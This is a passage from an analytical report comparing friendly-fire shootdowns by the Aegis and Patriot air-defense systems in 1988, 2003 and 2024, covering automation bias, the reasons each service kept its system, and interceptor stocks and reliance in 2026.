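| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | Correct altitude and civil code, but no aircraft type | A missile that was an aircraft, or did not exist | Friendly aircraft as unknown contacts |
| IFF | Worked, but the crew reported a military code | No reply from the Tornado; little relevance to the F/A-18 | Failed intermittently aboard the ship |
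| Faults known beforehand | An engineer had objected to the altitude display | Testers knew of misclassification, but crews did not learn of it | Sailors and commanders knew of IFF faults, but the watch did not |
| Who decided to fire | The captain | A lieutenant for the Tornado; nobody knowingly for the F/A-18, on Hawley's account | The captain |
| Check by other people | Officers accepted a false report of a descent | Two batteries and a command post reinforced one another's error | Objections were too weak or did not get through |
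| Link to other units | USS Sides, nearby, recognized the airliner's civil code | The Tornado's battery was isolated; the F/A-18's batteries were connected | People on the carrier knew the jet was friendly |

The human errors on the Gettysburg look most like those on the Vincennes. In both cases, a confused captain depended on a team that did not correct him, although correct information existed elsewhere on the ship or nearby. The changes that the Navy promised in 1988, to displays and the psychological testing of operators, would not have fixed this. Better hardware did not prevent it either. The Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, with networks that the Vincennes lacked. Those networks could have identified the jets, but they also gave the crew more equipment whose lack of a signal it could misinterpret.

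The equipment problems are closer to those of 2003. The Defense Science Board had been puzzled that nobody fixed Mode 4 after repeated warnings from exercises, and the Gettysburg went into combat with known faults in the equipment for its successor, Mode 5. The Army had also failed to relay warnings from Jordan to Kuwait about false tracks, and on the Gettysburg one shift failed to pass a warning to the next.

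Investigators criticized the crew for relying too heavily on technology, which is evidence against the idea that the Navy's practice protects it from automation bias. But the crew relied on technology differently from the Patriot crews. A Patriot computer classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas investigators have not published any finding that Aegis classified the F/A-18s as missiles by itself. The cruiser's crew seems to have labeled them missiles because the system did not identify them as friendly. This loosely resembles the omission errors in Skitka's experiments. The students failed to act, while the Gettysburg's crew acted wrongly, but both groups treated the lack of a signal as if the system had checked and found nothing.

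### One failure among many interceptions

The Gettysburg made its mistake during a long campaign in which Navy ships repeatedly fended off attacks. More than 30 surface warships took part. According to a chart in the investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

If each of 200 attacks had led to one correct engagement by an Aegis ship, the Gettysburg's two shots at friendly jets would make 2 wrong targets out of 202, or about 1 percent. Patriot's figure in 2003 was 18 percent. The number of Aegis engagements could differ from the number of attacks, however, because some weapons missed or were shot down by aircraft, and a single attack could involve several weapons. If Aegis ships fired in only a quarter of the attacks, the share would be 2 in 52, or about 4 percent. Even on that less favorable assumption, Aegis crews probably made fewer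 mistakes per engagement than the Patriot crews of 2003.

The proportion of wrong targets varies greatly with the period chosen. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the strike group destroyed two cruise missiles and two drones on the night of the shootdown. Counting the two friendly jets, two of the six targets were wrong, a worse proportion than Patriot's. The campaign figure, like Patriot's, depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launched.

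Counting only shots fired also leaves out near misses such as the Gettysburg's third target. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, and according to Business Insider, the missiles failed to reach it only because of a fault in the ship's radar. The incident shows that other forces in the Red Sea also had trouble recognizing friendly aircraft, though it is not evidence about Aegis crews.

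Press reports attribute the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 to a Kuwaiti fighter. Although Kuwait operates Patriot, the incident does not belong in the record of either Patriot or Aegis unless an official investigation finds otherwise.

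## Why neither service withdrew its system

The Navy kept Aegis in service after 1988 and again after 2024, and the Army kept Patriot after 2003. Officials published a good deal about how they would improve the two systems but much less about why they kept them.

After the Iraq war, the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, mainly considered whether the planned program could incorporate the lessons of the fighting. That program combined Patriot with the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which would replace it piece by piece until about 2015. In its public summary, the board recommended a "conservative course", in which the Army would maintain Patriot while developers proved the new parts. It expected Patriot to remain the main air and missile defense "well into the future". Neither the summary nor the U.S. Army's statement of December 2004, which calls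 Patriot "a unique and viable weapon", discusses withdrawal.

Much of the public argument in 1988 was about who or what had caused the error. Time magazine reported that while the Navy's findings were leaking to the press, a House committee led by Les Aspin held hearings on whether to compensate the victims' families. The psychologists' hearing that October was about research on stress.

This evidence shows that the 2003 task force began by assuming that the Army would keep Patriot. It cannot show whether officials considered withdrawal in other discussions, so any account of why the Army kept the system is partly a reconstruction.

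### Restricting Patriot instead of removing it

Commanders limited what Patriot crews could do instead of withdrawing the system completely. They put launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, and after the loss of the F/A-18 the Air Force required its own approval for every shot.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) states that the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past fratricide, although the mode remains in the system. The report does not date the change. On Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, automatic mode turned an order to get ready into a launch. By that account, the Army stopped using the feature most directly responsible for the shootdown and kept the rest of the system.

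That decision also weakens the old argument that operators could not approve every shot in a large missile raid. If the Congressional Research Service is right, a person approved each engagement when American crews faced Iran's ballistic missiles in 2026. But that approval may have been little more than a formality.

Forbidding Patriot to shoot at aircraft would not have saved any of the three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, and both crews believed they were facing missiles.

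A rule limiting which targets a crew may fire at works only if the crew knows what the target is. Because Patriot could misclassify an aircraft as a missile, commanders had to restrict shots at apparent missiles too if they wanted to protect pilots. The Air Force did this, and in Hawley's view it stopped Patriot from doing its job. A restriction strong enough to remove the danger to pilots was therefore close to withdrawing the system, at least until the Army had better software and training.

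### No substitute against missiles

Officials' clearest stated reason for keeping Patriot was that they needed it against ballistic missiles. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas it protected, and none caused damage or deaths. The Army claimed nine successes, while the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

The Board admitted that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short range made them harder to intercept, as did the coalition's wish to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

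How many lives did this save? Baker Spring, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds. He did not explain how he got that figure, and a rough calculation gives a smaller one. Fox News reported that Congress's auditors credited Patriot with at most four interceptions of 47 Scuds in 1991, so at least 43 got past it. One of them killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Counting only those deaths, the average was

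28 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.65

deaths per missile. At that rate, nine missiles would have killed about six people in 2003, compared with the three airmen whom Patriot killed.

This estimate is crude. It leaves out the Scuds' other victims, Iraq used different missiles in 2003, and all 28 deaths came from one hit. But the last problem also reflects a real pattern, in which most missiles kill nobody and a few kill dozens. Commanders who expected chemical warheads had good reason to care more about the worst hit than the average. The case for keeping Patriot in 2003 was therefore stronger than the comparison of six lives with three suggests, even if Spring's figure was too high.

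Ukraine ran short of Patriot interceptors and in July 2026 stopped only about 15 percent of Russian ballistic missiles, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Ukraine's Air Defense Disadvantage* (2026). European alternatives could not fill the gap. The American position is similar. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, writes that there are "no good alternatives" to Patriot and THAAD, an Army system that intercepts missiles at higher altitudes. Aegis ships can also stop ballistic missiles, but Park notes they are generally too far away.

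Evidence from 2026 can't show what the Army could have bought in 2003. The Pentagon was also partly responsible for the lack of a substitute. It had a successor, MEADS, in development, but more than a decade after MEADS should have replaced Patriot, the Army is still adding Patriot battalions.

Philip Coyle, the former head of Pentagon testing, told SpaceNews that commanders could not have thought Patriot very important in combat, because they had given its batteries so little information about friendly aircraft. Commanders can neglect a weapon they need, but Coyle's point counts against the idea that the Army kept Patriot after carefully weighing its value.

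Supporters of Aegis argued that aircraft carriers needed it to survive. Time described the system as the defensive backbone of the Navy's 14 carrier battle groups, and a congressional aide told the magazine, "If Aegis doesn't work, the carrier groups can't survive." Critics replied that Aegis was better suited to the open ocean than to the crowded Persian Gulf. If the critics were right, the Navy could have kept Aegis with the carriers and sent other ships into the Gulf. Admiral Crowe responded that ships in the Gulf were also under threat, from Silkworm missiles.

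### Blaming the crew or the machine

Another reason Pentagon officials had for keeping Aegis in 1988 was that it had worked. An official told ABC News that the system had functioned well and that human error was primarily responsible for the shootdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. If the sailors had misread correct data, removing the computer that supplied it would not obviously have helped.

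The ship's tapes support the factual part of this claim, since Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing. But Time reported that "more than a few Washington cynics" saw the timing of the leak as an attempt to head off criticism of Aegis. The aide who worried about the carriers also said the Navy "has to protect the Aegis". The Navy had a motive to blame its crew, but that does not mean the tapes were wrong.

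A more serious problem with the reasoning is that a system can record everything correctly and still be unsafe if ordinary crews under pressure can't reliably use what it shows them. The TADMUS experiments later suggested that this was true of the Navy's displays. "Human error" fairly described what happened aboard the Vincennes, but it didn't settle whether the equipment needed to change or whether the Navy should use it near an airport.

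Clearing Aegis of blame may have made it easier for the Navy to keep the system. That explanation hardly applies to Patriot, which the Army kept even though the British board and the Defense Science Board had blamed the machine as well as the people.

### Rare errors among many flights

The Army and the Defense Science Board both reported the two Patriot shootdowns alongside 41,000 coalition sorties. That comparison makes the errors look rare, but two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. Both used the number of flights to describe how difficult the battlefield was. Neither said that Patriot should stay in service because its errors were rare, so that reason is an inference.

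This inference is plausible because an official who thinks an error is rare is likely to look for a repair. The Air Force, whose pilots were at risk, was less patient and restricted Patriot during the war.

The argument from rarity is much weaker for Aegis in 1988. The Vincennes had been on duty in the Gulf only since late May, and according to Time its crew first saw combat on the morning of 3 July, the same day they shot down the airliner. The Navy could have cited the many airliners that Aegis ships had tracked without incident, but it had little experience of how crews behaved in combat.

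The 2026 war with Iran provides a far larger sample for Patriot. Coalition forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). If crews fired two at each target, that makes about 850 engagements. At the 2003 proportion, about 155 of them would have been against friendly aircraft. Losses on that scale could not have stayed secret, so the proportion must have fallen a great deal. It fell partly because Iran launched many more missiles than Iraq had, so the fall doesn't by itself show that a pilot is safer near a Patriot battery. This evidence also didn't exist in 2003, so no one could have used it then to justify keeping the system.

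### Money and ships already committed

By the time of the 1988 shootdown, the Navy had planned its future fleet around Aegis. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025) lists 27 Aegis cruisers bought between fiscal years 1978 and 1988. The last entered service in 1994. The Navy had also begun buying Aegis destroyers in fiscal year 1985. Aegis supplies these ships' sensors, computers, displays and launchers, so removing it would have meant rebuilding each ship or leaving it barely able to fight.

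The Army could have taken a Patriot battery out of service more easily than the Navy could have removed Aegis from a cruiser. But the Pentagon had invested heavily in Patriot too. Fox News put the cost of improvements between the 1991 Gulf War and early 2005 at more than $3 billion.

Officials did not publicly give past spending as a reason, and it would have been a poor one, because the money was gone whether or not the service kept the weapon. Outsiders suspect that budgets and careers mattered, though the evidence about careers is mostly circumstantial. Michael Eison, the government adviser to the Defense Science Board's task force, came from the Army office responsible for air and missile defense programs, which was unlikely to suggest ending one of them. He gave five of the seven briefings at the task force's first meeting, including those on Patriot's performance and the friendly-fire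 investigations.

Still, the task force criticized Patriot in public, so if the program office was trying to protect the system, it didn't entirely succeed.

The Navy's later decisions, though unrelated to Flight 655, also show that its past spending on Aegis did not completely commit it to the system. In 2004 and 2005 it retired its first five Aegis cruisers, including the Vincennes, because it judged them too expensive to modernize. From fiscal year 2006 to 2009 it bought no Aegis destroyers and instead bought three Zumwalt-class destroyers, which don't use the system. It then went back to buying Aegis destroyers.

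If the Navy had withdrawn Aegis in 1988, it would have had to pay for a replacement and defend its carriers with older ships until the replacement arrived. Those consequences were a better reason to keep Aegis than the money already spent on it.

### Allies and war plans

US allies also operated Patriot in the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board counted up to 22 firing units from four allied nations, alongside up to 40 American ones. In its statement, the Army reported 13 coalition batteries and described Patriot as defending "the U.S. and its allies". If the Army had declared its own batteries too dangerous to use, those governments would have had to decide whether to keep using theirs.

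That may have discouraged withdrawal, but the Army did not say so, and the behavior of allies is only weak evidence for it. Britain, which lost two airmen to Patriot, had the best reason to object, but it left the Americans to deal with the system.

Allied dependence explains even less about why the Navy kept Aegis, because foreign sales began only in the late 1980s. American war plans mattered more in 1988, because they relied on carriers, which relied on Aegis. This is the earlier argument about substitutes, applied to a whole fleet.

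Dependence on a system also comes partly from keeping it. Each year that Patriot stayed in service, more governments could order it and more war plans could rely on it, which made withdrawal harder. Reliance on Patriot in 2026 therefore can't explain why the Army kept it in 2003, though it helps explain why nobody is likely to reverse that decision.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Pentagon did cancel an automated air-defense weapon in this period, the Sergeant York, which had two radar-directed 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis. The Army wanted it to protect its armored units from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. A computer picked out and ranked the targets, and the crew decided whether to fire. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ended the program in August 1985, after the Pentagon spent about $1.8 billion on it. He said the gun did not effectively meet the growing threat and that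 further improvements were not worth their cost.

| | Sergeant York, 1985 | Aegis, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Early production | In service for five years | In service for about two decades |
| Evidence against its main threat | Disappointing operational tests | Tests that auditors had criticized, and little combat | Nine missiles engaged, at least eight successfully |
| What the service could use instead | Older guns and short-range missiles | Older ships without Aegis | A successor about a decade away |
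| Mistaken shootdowns | None in combat | One | Two |

A system was much easier to cancel before it was widely fielded. The Army had only a few dozen of the more than 600 guns it planned to buy, and no force in the field depended on them, so Weinberger could cancel the program and leave the Army's existing defenses as they were. Those defenses were not very good, but the tests had persuaded him that the new gun would not improve them enough.

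Test results clearly distinguish the Sergeant York from Patriot, which had just done its main job in a war, but less clearly from Aegis. In 1988 critics still complained that the Navy had never tested Aegis adequately. But Aegis had the advantage of already being at sea, and the Navy was building a fleet around it.

The most important difference between the gun and Patriot may be how they failed. Weinberger canceled the gun because it did too little against the enemy. Patriot hit enemy targets but also friendly ones, and the Army responded with repairs and restrictions. One cancellation can't establish a rule, but the contrast fits the reasons officials gave. They judged air-defense weapons mainly by whether they stopped attacks, and they treated mistaken shootdowns as a problem to reduce.

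### Reliance on Patriot in 2026

The Army now has 15 active Patriot battalions and plans to add one a year from fiscal year 2029 to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service. A new battalion of four batteries, with the IBCS network and the new all-round radar, costs about $1.8 billion. CSIS counts 18 countries that operate Patriot. The Congressional Research Service lists 19 foreign governments in connection with sales, but some are still waiting for delivery.

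The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used up interceptors far faster than industry could make them. The coalition fired 1,700 in the first five weeks, nearly three years of production at about 600 a year. By late July the United States had used about 65 percent of its prewar stock, according to a CSIS estimate that Army Times (2026) reported. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that 759 to 827 were left.

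A CSIS study of 10 November estimated that the United States had used 1,596 to 1,697 of its 2,330 PAC-3 interceptors, the type designed for ballistic missiles, according to Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem. Rakiety PAC-3 MSE nie mogą powstać bez krytycznych dostaw*. That leaves 633 to 734, and about 400 older interceptors may also remain. The New York Times reported more than 1,500 used and up to almost 1,700 left, according to Sada El-Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*. CSIS works from public information, while the newspaper relied on officials familiar with the stocks. The two roughly agree on how many interceptors the United States has fired and differ mainly on how many it had to begin with.

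The US is also short of Patriot missiles in Europe. *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are 'beyond critical'* (Burrows and Finley, 2026) quotes an American defense official who described the shortage in those words and thought American forces there would have only a "very limited" ability to stop even a single ballistic missile.

The Pentagon has responded by buying more Patriot interceptors. In July the Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for the newest version through fiscal year 2032. The company delivered 620 in 2025 and plans to reach 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that stocks will take three years or more to return to their prewar level.

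Some Patriot customers are looking at other systems, though delivery times seem to worry them more than safety. Denmark dropped its request for Patriot in September 2025 and chose a French-Italian system, partly because it would arrive sooner. Switzerland now expects its Patriots five to seven years late and has approached French, Israeli and South Korean manufacturers about a second system, according to Portal Obronny's *Niedobór pocisków uderza w NATO?*. The Straits Times' *US warns allies of missile delivery delays due to shortage* reported that Washington has warned allies to expect delays of up to five years in key weapons.

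Scarcity might also affect mistaken shootdowns. A crew with few interceptors, each costing more than $5 million, has an extra reason to check a doubtful track before firing. It also has less chance of recovering if it wrongly ignores a missile at first, because it may not have a second shot.

### Reliance on Aegis in 2026

The Navy relies on Aegis even more completely than the Army relies on Patriot. All its cruisers and destroyers except the three Zumwalts carry the system. Under plans from 2024, the last two cruisers would retire in fiscal year 2027, but the Navy had bought 94 Aegis destroyers by fiscal year 2024. It expected 56 Aegis ships to be able to defend against ballistic missiles by the end of fiscal year 2025 and 69 by 2030. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway also operate Aegis ships or plan to, and Poland and Romania host land-based versions.

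On 14 September 2026, 15 American destroyers were in the Red Sea and the Arabian Sea, according to Military Times' *US Navy destroyers tested in Middle East as demands mount* (2026). That is about a fifth of the number the Navy had received by August 2023. USS Spruance, which fought in the region this year, destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a 12-month deployment, according to Naval Today's *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026). USS Carney alone made 51 engagements in the earlier campaign against the Houthis.

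Even this fleet is too small for everything commanders want from it. The general in charge of US forces in Europe asked for an air-defense destroyer beyond the five based in Spain, warning that without it he would have to choose between defending Israel and defending the United States (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. European Command Needs Extra Destroyer to Defend Israel*). The Navy used its Standard Missiles less heavily in the war than the Army used Patriot, and CSIS expects stocks of the two main types, SM-3 and SM-6, to recover in about two years. In August the Pentagon signed seven-year agreements with Boeing and RTX to expand production of SM-3 parts (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with Boeing, RTX to boost production of SM-3 components*).

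The Navy also plans to arm some Aegis destroyers with the newest Patriot interceptor, which will require software changes to both Aegis and the missile. Lockheed Martin expects a first test on land in early 2027 and a working version aboard ships in 2028.
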